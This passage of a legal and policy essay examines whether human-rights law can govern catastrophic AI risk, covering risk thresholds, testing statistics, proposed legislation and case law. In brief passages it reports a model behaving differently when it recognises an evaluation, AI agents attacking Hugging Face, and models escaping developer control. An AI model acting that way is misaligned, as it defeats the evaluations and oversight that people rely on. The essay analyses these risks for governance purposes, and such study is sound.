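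The United States has itself sought redress for cross-border harm, winning compensation from Canada in the Trail Smelter case. That ruling supports a duty to prevent serious harm to other countries, but it does not show that a UN body must supervise the duty, because the two governments agreed on the arbitration between themselves.

A state also keeps its treaty duties when it objects to a forum. The United States ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, which requires it to protect life whether or not it attends the Council. This gives people in Dhaka less protection than it might, because American governments have long held that the Covenant does not apply outside US territory. China signed the same treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it. China has ratified the parallel covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which the United States has signed but not ratified,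 so each country has accepted the treaty that suits its own argument about AI.

Harm that crosses borders also bears on the development argument. A country with almost no AI industry can still suffer from an engineered pandemic or the failure of a foreign payment system. Exclusion from the technology does not protect it, so it has as much reason as any other country to want safety guarantees.

Whether Egypt could accept a safety guarantee would probably depend on the terms. A guarantee would be easier to support if all countries helped set the standard, richer countries paid for testing laboratories elsewhere, and newcomers did not face higher barriers than the present leaders. These terms are compatible with Türk's demand, but meeting them would take money and years of negotiation. The American position would allow Washington to require guarantees from its own companies or agree on them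 with allies, but it excludes a guarantee that companies owe to the world through the UN. Lovelace's stated aim of accelerating AI also makes a strict national guarantee less likely, although her argument about the UN does not depend on that aim.

Governments' general statements for or against a UN role in AI may be a poor guide to their positions on military AI. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Russia, the United States, Britain and France all voted against. A year later Russia asked the UN to take the central role in discussing AI, but only for civilian uses.

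### Where the earlier sponsors stand

The European governments that sponsored most of the Council's earlier texts on technology reject the American view of the UN. They voted for the scientific panel. In August 2025 Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the agreement to create it showed that the UN was still relevant. South Korea, which led the Council's 2025 resolution, joined an EU statement welcoming the panel's appointment.

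The EU differs from the development-first governments mainly over who should oversee whom. The EU wants independent scientists, and it wants companies and civil society to take part in the Global Dialogue alongside governments. The Group of 77 puts more weight on sovereignty and on equal participation by states. Under the European approach, a digital-rights group from Cairo might get a hearing that its own government would prefer to deny it. The EU also accepts binding limits on AI in its own market through its AI Act, so it can ask others for limits without exempting itself.

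The old coalition is not entirely united. Brazil helped lead the Council's 2023 resolution, but in November 2026 it voted for the Russian draft that the EU opposed. The Europeans do not all agree even on testing frontier AI. According to Mills, Britain declined to sign the declaration led by Finland and Norway, as did China and the United States.

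## The view that catastrophic risk needs risk limits and inspection

If governments agreed to test frontier AI before release, as Finland and Norway proposed, they would still have to decide what result is good enough. One argument against relying on human rights for that decision is that catastrophic risk needs a stated limit, and inspectors who can check whether a developer keeps to it. This argument can draw on moral philosophers who study risk, legal scholars who study AI, and the practice of industrial safety regulators, though few of them make the whole argument themselves.

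### Why rights do not supply a number

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a chance of harm can be and still violate somebody's rights. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, worked through the possible answers. If the right to life forbade every act that might kill somebody, nobody could drive through a town. A limit on probability of, say, one in a million would allow driving, but a theory of rights has no method for choosing that limit, so it has to come from outside the theory. Traditional theories set no minimum size for a harm, since they count even the theft of a penny as a violation, and Hansson sees no principled way for them to set a minimum probability either.

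Any fixed limit also gives odd results. In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith imagines a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour with a revolver picked at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. Each revolver has six chambers, so the neighbour's chance of death is 1 in 600,000. A limit of 1 in 500,000 would permit this, although the man has plainly wronged his neighbour.

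Smith also discusses a man who can dump a toxic chemical in either a pond or a river. The pond is shared with one neighbour, who would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. The river would expose a million people to a one in a million chance each. If rights protect people only against risks above 1 in 100,000, dumping the chemical in the river violates nobody's rights, yet the chance that somebody is harmed is nearly two in three. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie concluded in 1986 that theories of rights favour spreading risk thinly, according to Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*. This is a serious weakness when such theories are applied to frontier AI, because a catastrophe could threaten billions of people while the risk to each stayed small.

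Legal scholars also worry that rights mainly protect people who can show an injury of their own. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes harm to individuals and groups from harm to society, such as a corrupted election, which also affects voters who were not manipulated. A person may not know that an AI system harmed her, or may find the harm too small to justify a lawsuit. Smuha concludes that human-rights remedies offer only "partial solace". Her examples are facial recognition, voter manipulation and automated public decisions. The gap in protection is wider for a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, because nobody can show an injury before it begins.

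Smuha, a sympathetic critic, calls human rights an essential framework. In *Beyond a Human Rights-based approach to AI Governance*, she examines the charges that they are too Western, individualistic, narrow and abstract, but argues that they can still guide AI governance. She wants to add three measures from environmental law: compulsory impact assessments with public comment, an independent agency that gathers information, and a right for anyone to challenge certain official decisions in court without proving personal harm.

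*The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* says that international human rights law provides authoritative definitions of contested terms such as fairness and equality. These definitions help a court decide whether a hiring tool discriminates, but a regulator can't use them to decide what chance of a pandemic to accept. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) defends rights as a foundation for AI safety, but concedes that they are only part of a solution and that some structural risks are very hard to predict.

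### One chance in ten thousand, in two forms

Suppose a technology gives each of the world's 8 billion people a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. In one version, the deaths are independent, like household accidents. In the other, a single event that would kill everyone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year.

| | Independent deaths | One event that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's yearly risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
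| Expected deaths a year | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| A typical year | About 800,000 people die | Nobody dies |
| Chance of extinction within a century | Effectively zero | About 1% |

An individual-rights test compares each person's risk with a limit, so if each person's risk is the same, it gives the same answer whether people would die independently or all at once. A legal system that relies on complaints would do worse, because if everyone died at once, no bereaved families would be left to sue.

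The severity test in the UN Guiding Principles excludes likelihood, so it would rank the single event first even if its chance were one in a trillion.

An expected-loss test, a standard tool of risk analysis, multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. The result is 800,000 deaths a year in both versions, so this test does not distinguish them either. Hansson explains that averages mislead here because extinction happens at most once, so chance cannot even out as it does over many road accidents. If a seat-belt law cuts expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, for example, about 100 fewer people will die each year. An analyst could count the people who would never be born, which would make extinction far worse, but the answer would then depend on how much weight the analyst gave those lives.

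So anyone who gives up rights for expected losses still needs a separate limit for large single events. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace and industrial safety, has published limits of both kinds. For the risk of death, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives these guidelines:

- A worker's risk becomes unacceptable above about 1 in 1,000 a year.
- For a member of the public who bears a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year.
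- Below 1 in a million a year the risk is broadly acceptable. Between that figure and the upper limit, it is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.
- An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

Both versions of the example fall exactly on the limit for the public. If a regulator applied the 50-death limit literally, it would permit the extinction event, because 1 in 10,000 is rarer than 1 in 5,000. HSE refers readers to methods for adapting the limit to other numbers of deaths. A simple method makes the permitted frequency inversely proportional to the number of deaths, which gives about 1 in 800 billion a year for 8 billion deaths.

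HSE did not intend the limit for this use, and warns that it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even a burst dam. But the calculation shows that a regulator could write a numerical rule that treats the two versions differently, and that the choice of method would matter a great deal.

### What clean tests can prove

A limit is useful only if somebody can tell whether a system meets it. Suppose a developer runs an AI agent through *n* trials and the agent never does the dangerous thing. If the agent fails in a proportion *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

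(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If customers gave the agent a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. To lower this upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in a million, the developer would need about 3 million clean trials.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful for AI. Every trial uses the same model, so one flaw can affect all of them, and a developer may learn little more from 3,000 rewordings of a request than from a handful. Agents can also influence each other, so the 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face are not 700 independent pieces of evidence.

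The trials must also be representative of real use. Customers will set tasks that no tester imagined, and attackers will search for the rare input that makes the agent fail. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it was probably being tested. Evaluators cannot run a trial of extinction, so they can only test for earlier steps, such as escape from a closed environment, and then argue about what might follow.

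Toxicologists face a milder form of the problem, which Hansson calls an "ethical gap". Even sensitive studies of human populations can miss a 1 in 100 increase in the lifetime risk of death, but people usually propose limits of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. A regulator can bridge the gap with a safety factor, for example by permitting only a thousandth of the smallest dose known to do harm. AI models have no equivalent of a dose. A developer can restrict an agent's access to tools, but halving that access would not necessarily halve the risk.

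This is as much a problem for numerical limits as for Türk's demand for guarantees. No feasible number of trials could confirm a limit as strict as 1 in 800 billion, so a regulator would have to rely on other evidence about how a system works and what stops it from doing harm.

### Who sets the limit in 2026

For now, developers mostly set their own limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the British nuclear industry's numerical limits with frontier developers' capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop, for instance when a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), 16 developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks that define such thresholds. *Toward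 Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that no set of thresholds is universally accepted.

These thresholds measure what a model can do, which is easier to test than the probability of a disaster, but their wording can make them weaker than they look. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's commitment to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios and the company cannot mitigate the risk. If a competitor's model already makes the same attack possible, the new one arguably doesn't enable it uniquely. Developers often use similar reasoning about "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises them for choosing inconsistent baselines. Ten companies could each truthfully say that their model adds only a small risk while the total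 risk kept growing.

Legislators have used a cruder threshold, based on how much computation goes into training a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A public authority sets the threshold and can check fairly easily whether a model exceeds it, but training computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

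A safety case requires the developer to argue in writing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator then looks for flaws in the argument. The maker of an agent for electricity networks, for example, might argue that the agent cannot reach the controls that could cause a lasting blackout, and submit design documents and records of outside experts who tried to reach them and failed. This approach relies less on counting trials without a failure.

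British chemical plants already work under a similar rule. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, an operator must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. Below that level, it must still show that it has done what is reasonably practicable, with more detail for higher risks. The regulator sets the limits, and the operator must prove that it meets them. An AI developer can write a safety case today but has no agreed limits of this kind to meet.

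Under licensing, a company needs permission to build or sell a system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute the most advanced models, and the department could inspect them before release. Officials would thus decide how much risk to accept from systems short of superintelligence. The bill was still in committee in November.

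Anthropic has drafted a bill that relies more on outside inspection. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the largest developers and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Only a federal judge in Washington could block a model, at the department's request, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

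Anthropic's draft bill and HSE's limit for industrial accidents both use a figure of 50 deaths, but only HSE attaches a frequency to it. Under the draft, a judge would have to decide what counts as a foreseeable, near-term risk. An extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year might well not qualify. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* points out that the law would regulate Anthropic, which wrote the threshold.

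The House FRONTIER Act would let the government halt dangerous deployments, according to The News International. A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such rules give officials information but don't limit how much risk a developer may take.

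In a treaty with red lines, states would set the limit together. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign with signatories worldwide, asks for clear and verifiable thresholds for unacceptable risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces the idea to the laws of war, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. As with the ban on torture, no benefit can justify crossing a red line. Inspectors would still have to establish whether a particular model had crossed it, using tests with the weaknesses described above.

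### What the numbers leave out

Defenders of rights reply that a number cannot settle who may impose a risk on whom. Hansson, who showed how badly theories of rights handle probability, also gives one of the best examples for this reply. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so under an expected-loss test the manager should send in the repairman. Hansson thinks that a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to sacrifice one person like this.

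The calculation also leaves out whether the repairman volunteered. Hansson writes that risks are "taken, run, or imposed", and the difference matters morally. He proposes that everyone has a presumptive right not to face risks that others create, and that only a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage can override it. For example, drivers endanger each other, but they all benefit from being able to drive. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* similarly argues that an unqualified right against risk is unworkable, but that an ethics of rights cannot treat imposed risks as insignificant. Under Hansson's rule, an AI developer could not justify a risk by adding up the benefits to the world. It would have to show what each person put at risk, such as a woman in Dhaka, gains from the arrangement and why that share is fair.

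Access Now accuses even moderate groups concerned with existential risk of a "radically utilitarian" approach to governing AI. That is a fair criticism of anyone who only compares expected deaths, but it poorly describes how regulators use risk limits. HSE bases its upper limits on what it calls an equity-based criterion, which assumes that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. It normally treats a risk above the limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and weighs costs against benefits mostly for risks below it.

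HSE also did not calculate its numbers from first principles. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE quotes him as writing that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". The 50-death limit goes back to a group of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. After Parliament had discussed the danger and the operators had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The number came from a political process that answered to the people at risk, which is roughly what Türk's argument about consent requires.

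Human rights can explain why a limit should exist and why a company should not choose it alone, but they are less useful for deciding how high the limit should be. Extinction is also hard to judge by fairness, because everyone would bear the same risk. People could object to an unequal share of the benefits or to having no say, but not to unequal exposure. A regulator would still need a separate limit to distinguish extinction from 800,000 unconnected deaths.

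The EU AI Act contains both approaches. It sorts AI into tiers by risk, and understands risk as risk to "health, safety or fundamental rights" (Smuha and Yeung, 2025, *The European Union's AI Act*). It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and must be able to spread widely. A model that helps someone make a pathogen could pose such a risk, and so could one that screens out millions of job applicants because of their ethnicity.

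Scholars disagree about whether the EU AI Act succeeds in combining risk regulation with fundamental rights. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, sees fundamental rights as central to the Act's risk-based framework. Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, warn that combining product safety and fundamental rights in one law may deliver too little of both, while *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that moving from a rights-based to a risk-based approach weakens human rights protection. Smuha and Yeung object that the Act leaves critical tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight. For systemic risk, these tasks include setting the limit, because the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers that sign it to write their own criteria for how much risk is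 acceptable.

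## Whether the duty to protect life covers a catastrophe that has not happened

Türk assumes that governments must already protect people from foreseeable threats to their lives, even if they never pass a law on AI. But a complaint about the right to life usually follows a death, and no AI catastrophe has killed anyone. The best guide to how the law treats such a danger is what human-rights bodies have decided about nuclear tests, an unsafe rubbish tip and climate change.

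### What the Human Rights Committee has written

The main text is the Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, which interprets Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the article that protects life. A general comment is a treaty body's published interpretation of the treaty it monitors. It is influential but does not bind governments, which sometimes dispute it.

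In paragraph 7, the Committee extends the duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations that can result in loss of life", and adds that a state may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. The first case it cites for this, however, concerned a Zambian politician whom police had shot and wounded, so the threat to his life was not speculative.

Paragraph 18 covers threats from "private persons and entities", which include AI companies. Paragraph 21 requires states to take only reasonable measures that "do not impose disproportionate burdens on them", so a government need not prevent every death that a company might cause.

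The Committee also names several dangers that bear on AI. In paragraph 26 it asks states to prepare, where necessary, for disasters such as radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". Such disruption resembles the loss of water and heating that Türk described in his letter. The paragraph deals with emergency planning, so it would support a plan to keep hospitals running when their computers fail, but it does not address which models a company may train.

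Paragraph 66 is probably the firmest basis in the general comment for restricting a frontier model. It requires states to take "all necessary measures" to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state actors. If a model could guide a terrorist group through making a pathogen, a government could hardly meet this duty while letting anybody download the model. This argument doesn't depend on a new theory about AI, because biological weapons are already illegal.

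Paragraph 65 comes nearest to a safety guarantee. The Committee thinks that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment should not be "developed and put into operation" unless their use has been shown to conform with the right to life. Türk wants similar proof in advance for advanced AI. But the Committee was writing about machines that states build or buy to kill, and a company can reply that its general-purpose model is not meant for killing. The phrase "and put into operation" also leaves it unclear whether development alone would break the rule.

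The text therefore supports a duty to act before a catastrophe. It is much harder for anyone to hold a state to that duty.

### Whether the risk is real enough

In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume underground nuclear tests on the Pacific atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa. Residents of Tahiti complained to the Human Rights Committee. They feared cancer from escaping radiation and contaminated fish, and they argued that the explosions would crack the atolls further and make a catastrophic accident more likely. They wanted the Committee to ask France to stop until an independent international commission had found the tests without risk.

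That request closely resembles a demand for a safety guarantee. The Committee declined to make the request at two successive sessions, and France carried out six tests.

In *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), the Human Rights Committee ruled the complaint inadmissible, so it never decided whether France's nuclear tests had violated the Covenant. The complainants had to show that France had already harmed their enjoyment of a right or that there was "a real threat" that it would, and the Committee found that they had shown neither. It called their claim about a catastrophic accident "highly controversial even in concerned scientific circles" and said it could not establish whether the claim was correct.

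A complaint about human extinction from AI would meet the same difficulty. Researchers disagree about whether a future model is likely to escape human control, and a committee that decides cases on written submissions is badly placed to settle the question. The test is also somewhat unfair, because people exposed to a risk may be unable to prove it when nobody has let them examine the evidence. The Tahitians' lawyer complained that France was secretive about its nuclear tests and that no independent international body had investigated them. A frontier developer likewise holds most of the evidence about its models.

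Ten years later, more than 2,000 Dutch citizens complained that their government regarded the use of nuclear weapons as potentially lawful. They argued that imminence means something different for nuclear weapons than for any other subject. This was their best point, because a person who waits until a missile is on its way has no time to complain. In *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), the Human Rights Committee did not take up that argument. It looked for an existing or imminent violation "specific to each of them", found none, and rejected the complaint.

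A case about a rubbish tip in Istanbul ended differently. In May 1991 experts appointed by a local court reported that the tip had nothing to prevent a methane explosion. The authorities argued over who was responsible and left the tip open. On 28 April 1993 it exploded and killed nine relatives of Öneryıldız, who lived nearby.

In *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. Officials "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk. Almost two years passed between the report and the explosion, so "immediate" evidently did not mean within days. The Court accepted that the authorities should not face an impossible or disproportionate burden, but it considered a gas-extraction system affordable.

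The ruling also places a broader duty on states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of any dangerous industrial activity, with rules that fit the level of risk to human life. Turkey objected that on this reasoning merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station could amount to a violation. The European Court of Human Rights answered that the right to life still applies when a risk is uncertain, and that the uncertainty matters when judges decide whether the state did enough.

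The three cases are compatible. Öneryıldız went to court after a disaster, with evidence of a written warning that described the fault and of a known remedy. The Tahitian and Dutch complainants came before any disaster, with a danger that the Committee could not verify or did not think imminent. Even so, the Court found that Turkey's duty arose before the explosion, when officials should have acted on the risk.

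For AI, the outcome would depend on which danger is at issue. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack resembles the Istanbul experts' report in some respects, since outsiders wrote it and it describes what the agents did. A government that hosts a developer of such agents could not plausibly call another damaging break-in unforeseeable. By contrast, an Anthropic employee's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify a fault that an engineer can inspect or a part that somebody failed to install.

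### Who is a victim when everyone is at risk

Human-rights courts normally require a complainant to be a victim, someone whom the state's conduct has personally affected. This keeps courts from becoming a forum where anyone can challenge any policy. The European Convention on Human Rights does not allow complaints brought purely in the public interest, which lawyers call *actio popularis*.

This rule is hard to apply to climate change, which affects everyone to some degree. An association of older Swiss women and four individual women argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy endangered them, since heatwaves are especially deadly for older people. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) states that judges would end up directing general policy if everyone at risk could sue, but that even obvious government failures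 would escape review if nobody could.

The Court's solution was to treat individuals and associations differently. To bring a case, an individual must be highly exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for personal protection. This threshold is "especially high", and none of the four women met it. An association may bring a case if it is lawfully established, exists to defend the rights of the people affected, and is genuinely representative of them. It does not have to show that any of its members would qualify alone.

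The Court ruled for the association, finding that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the Convention, on private and family life, by failing to take sufficient measures against climate change. It accepted that climate change can also engage the right to life where there is a serious and sufficiently ascertainable threat, but it did not base its finding on that right.

The individual test could never work for extinction, because nobody would be more exposed than anyone else. Older women could at least say that heat endangered them more than it endangered their grandchildren. The European Court of Human Rights has a special rule for associations, but it justified that rule by features of climate change, including the agreements in which governments had already acknowledged the danger and promised to reduce it. States have no agreement on AI comparable with the temperature goals of the Paris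 Agreement. A court could extend the rule to AI, but it would have to find other reasons.

Oddly, the law makes it easier to bring a case over a danger to a few people than over a danger to many. If an AI agent threatened the computers of one hospital, its patients could show a personal risk that people elsewhere did not share.

Two other parts of the Swiss ruling would help a complaint about AI. When Switzerland suggested that its emissions were too small to matter to the global climate, the Court replied that a state cannot evade its share of responsibility by pointing to other states. The Court also did not require the association to prove that Swiss action would have prevented the harm. It was enough that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

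Governments that host AI companies often make a version of the Swiss argument, saying that a rival country will build the same system if they hold their companies back. This would not be a complete defence under the Court's test. The United States could do far more about frontier AI than Switzerland can about the climate, because so many of the leading developers are American. But the argument about rivals is stronger than Switzerland's argument that its emissions are small, because a pause in one country might move the most advanced work to a less careful developer, while cutting Swiss emissions does not make the climate worse. A court would have to consider whether a particular measure would reduce the danger.

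The Court also faulted Switzerland for not quantifying its limits on greenhouse gases, "through a carbon budget or otherwise". It gave the government less freedom over whether to set adequate targets than over how to meet them. A court could in principle take the same approach to AI, requiring a government to set a limit on catastrophic risk but leaving most of the policy to the government. Such a limit would be harder to define than a carbon budget, because officials can't measure the chance that a model escapes control the way they can count tonnes of carbon dioxide.

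### What a host state owes people abroad

The Covenant protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. In paragraph 63 of the general comment, the Human Rights Committee interprets jurisdiction to include people abroad whose lives the state's activities affect "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Paragraph 22 applies the same idea in requiring a state to take appropriate measures so that companies based in its territory respect the right to life of people abroad.

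If a French developer's agent broke into a hospital network in Dhaka and shut it down, the effect would be direct, and after the events of July 2026 it would be hard to call it unforeseeable. The case would be different if a criminal in a third country used the French company's model to make a pathogen, and the disease reached Dhaka through an airport. The French government may well have foreseen this kind of misuse, but the deaths would also depend on the criminal's choices and the spread of the disease. A committee that applied the word "direct" strictly could reject the second complaint even though it concerned many more deaths.

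The most helpful precedent is *Sacchi v. Argentina*, which the Committee on the Rights of the Child decided in 2021. Sixteen children, including Greta Thunberg, complained about the emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The Committee accepted that a state can have jurisdiction over children abroad, even without any control over them, if it controls the source of the emissions and could reasonably foresee the harm.

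This reasoning applies fairly well to AI, because the host state has authority over the developer's offices, staff and often its data centres, even when the people at risk live on another continent. But the children lost because they had not first taken their complaints to the courts of the five countries.

The European Court of Human Rights takes a narrower view of jurisdiction, which it regards as mainly territorial. On the day it ruled for the Swiss women, it dismissed a case that young people from Portugal had brought against 32 other countries over their emissions. The United States takes a still narrower view, that the Covenant does not apply beyond US borders.

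For a risk that is global from the start, the wider view, under which control over the source of a danger is enough to create a duty, seems more reasonable, provided that the duty is limited to measures the state can actually take. Critics have a point that the government hosting a frontier developer could then owe duties to almost everyone on Earth, most of whom cannot vote in its elections or pay for its regulators. But under the narrower view, a company could endanger eight billion people while its government owed a duty under the treaty only to its own residents.

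### Whether people not yet born have claims

Türk mentioned a generation that will inherit the consequences of decisions about AI. Those young adults are alive, so they already have rights. People who do not yet exist have a weaker legal position.

In paragraph 62 of the general comment, the Human Rights Committee describes environmental damage and climate change as threats to the ability of "present and future generations" to enjoy the right to life. It tells states to assess environmental effects and pay due regard to precaution. But future people still have no way to complain, because the Covenant's complaints procedure is open only to individuals who already exist.

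In the Swiss climate case, the European Court of Human Rights let associations sue partly because it recognised that the people who will suffer most from climate change are poorly represented in today's politics. It also said that states should act in time to protect people within their jurisdiction whose rights may suffer severe and irreversible harm in the future. A government can therefore have a duty that takes later generations into account even though nobody in those generations can enforce it.

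The comparison between climate change and AI works for lasting damage that leaves survivors. If an AI-assisted pandemic destroyed a country's medical system, children born ten years later would live with the result, much as they would live with a hotter climate. Extinction is different because the future people would never be born, and it is doubtful that people who never exist can have their right to life violated.

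Extinction would kill everyone now alive, and human-rights law already recognises each person's right to life. A complaint about extinction therefore does not need to rely on the loss of all future generations, which some philosophers think is the worst thing about extinction but which has no obvious place in human-rights law.

### What the climate opinions of 2025 add

Two international courts gave advisory opinions on climate change in 2025. The Inter-American Court's opinion recognised a right to a healthy climate and connected it with the interests of future generations. The Office took its "enhanced" standard of due diligence from this opinion. In July the International Court of Justice advised that every state has a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate system. This duty carries a stringent standard of diligence, and a state may fall short of that standard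 by failing to regulate private companies.

The duty to prevent serious harm across borders is part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Because states owe this duty to each other, it avoids two of the problems with individual complaints. In a claim against the United States, Bangladesh would not have to prove that its citizens were under American jurisdiction, or find one person more at risk than everybody else. It would still need a court with power over the United States, which withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

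The International Court also treated precaution as part of due diligence. A state facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage cannot wait for full scientific certainty before it acts. This is an argument against a government waiting for scientists to agree before it regulates frontier AI. But it does not establish how much evidence is needed to call something a threat, which is what people mostly disagree about.

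The evidence on climate change is also far better. In the Swiss case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted "as a matter of fact" that there were sufficiently reliable indications that human-made climate change exists and seriously threatens human rights. Switzerland did not deny the emergency, and heatwaves had already caused tens of thousands of premature deaths in Europe. Scientists can measure emissions, trace them to countries and estimate the deaths from a heatwave. The judges could also rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which attaches a level of confidence to each of its main findings.

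Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI rest on expert judgment, because nobody has observed such an event and there is no equivalent of a temperature record from which to project it. Since experts who examine the same incident can reasonably reach very different figures, a judge asked to take the probability "as a matter of fact" would have no agreed figure to use.

The annual reports of the General Assembly's scientific panel on AI might eventually give courts something to cite, at least for narrower dangers such as cyberattacks. If governments accepted the panel's findings as they have largely accepted those on climate change, courts would find it easier to treat the risk as real. A test showing that a particular model can help a novice make a pathogen is also much closer to the evidence courts are used to than a forecast of human extinction is.

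### A complaint from Dhaka

Suppose a nurse in Dhaka believes that a developer abroad is about to train a model that could escape control and kill everyone. She complains to the Human Rights Committee that the host government has violated her right to life by allowing it. The complaint would have to pass these steps:

1. **A state that accepts complaints.** If the developer is American or Chinese, the case ends here, because neither country has ratified the protocol that lets individuals complain under the Covenant. France and the Netherlands accept complaints, as the nuclear cases show, so suppose that the developer is French.

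2. **National courts first.** The nurse must normally use the remedies available in France before she goes to the Committee. The children in *Sacchi* failed at this point. She could argue that French courts offered her no effective remedy, but she would need a good reason for not trying them. A lawsuit might take years, by which time the company would probably have trained the model.

3. **Jurisdiction.** She would rely on paragraphs 22 and 63 of the general comment. France can regulate the company, and the harm in Dhaka would follow from the model's own actions. She might well succeed here, although France would say that an escape from control is neither direct nor reasonably foreseeable.

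4. **Victim status.** The complaint would probably fail at this step. The Committee asked the Dutch complainants for an existing or imminent violation specific to each of them, and the nurse faces the same danger as everybody else. Joining an association would not help, because the Covenant's procedure has no equivalent of the route that the Swiss women used.

5. **Proof of a real threat.** Even if the Committee relaxed the rule on victims, it would have to assess a scientific dispute. In the French nuclear case it declined to do so. The nurse would need more than forecasts, perhaps test results showing that this model evades its supervisors, and the company may be the only one who has them.

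6. **The state's conduct.** If she got this far, she would have to show that France had failed to take reasonable measures. France would point to the EU AI Act and its rules for the most capable models. She could answer that developers largely set their own risk limits under those rules. A committee that gives governments room to choose their methods might still find that France had done enough.

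Her chances would improve if an earlier model from the same company had broken into her hospital's network, French experts had warned of a repeat, and the government had ignored them. Her case would then look much more like the one from Istanbul, because she would belong to a limited group of people at risk, the threat would be documented, and officials would have failed to take an affordable measure.

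That comparison gives a practical reason for Türk's demands about incident reports and outside investigators. Besides helping engineers, such reports can show what a government knew, making it harder for officials to claim later that a disaster was unforeseeable.

### What a court could order and what a state must do

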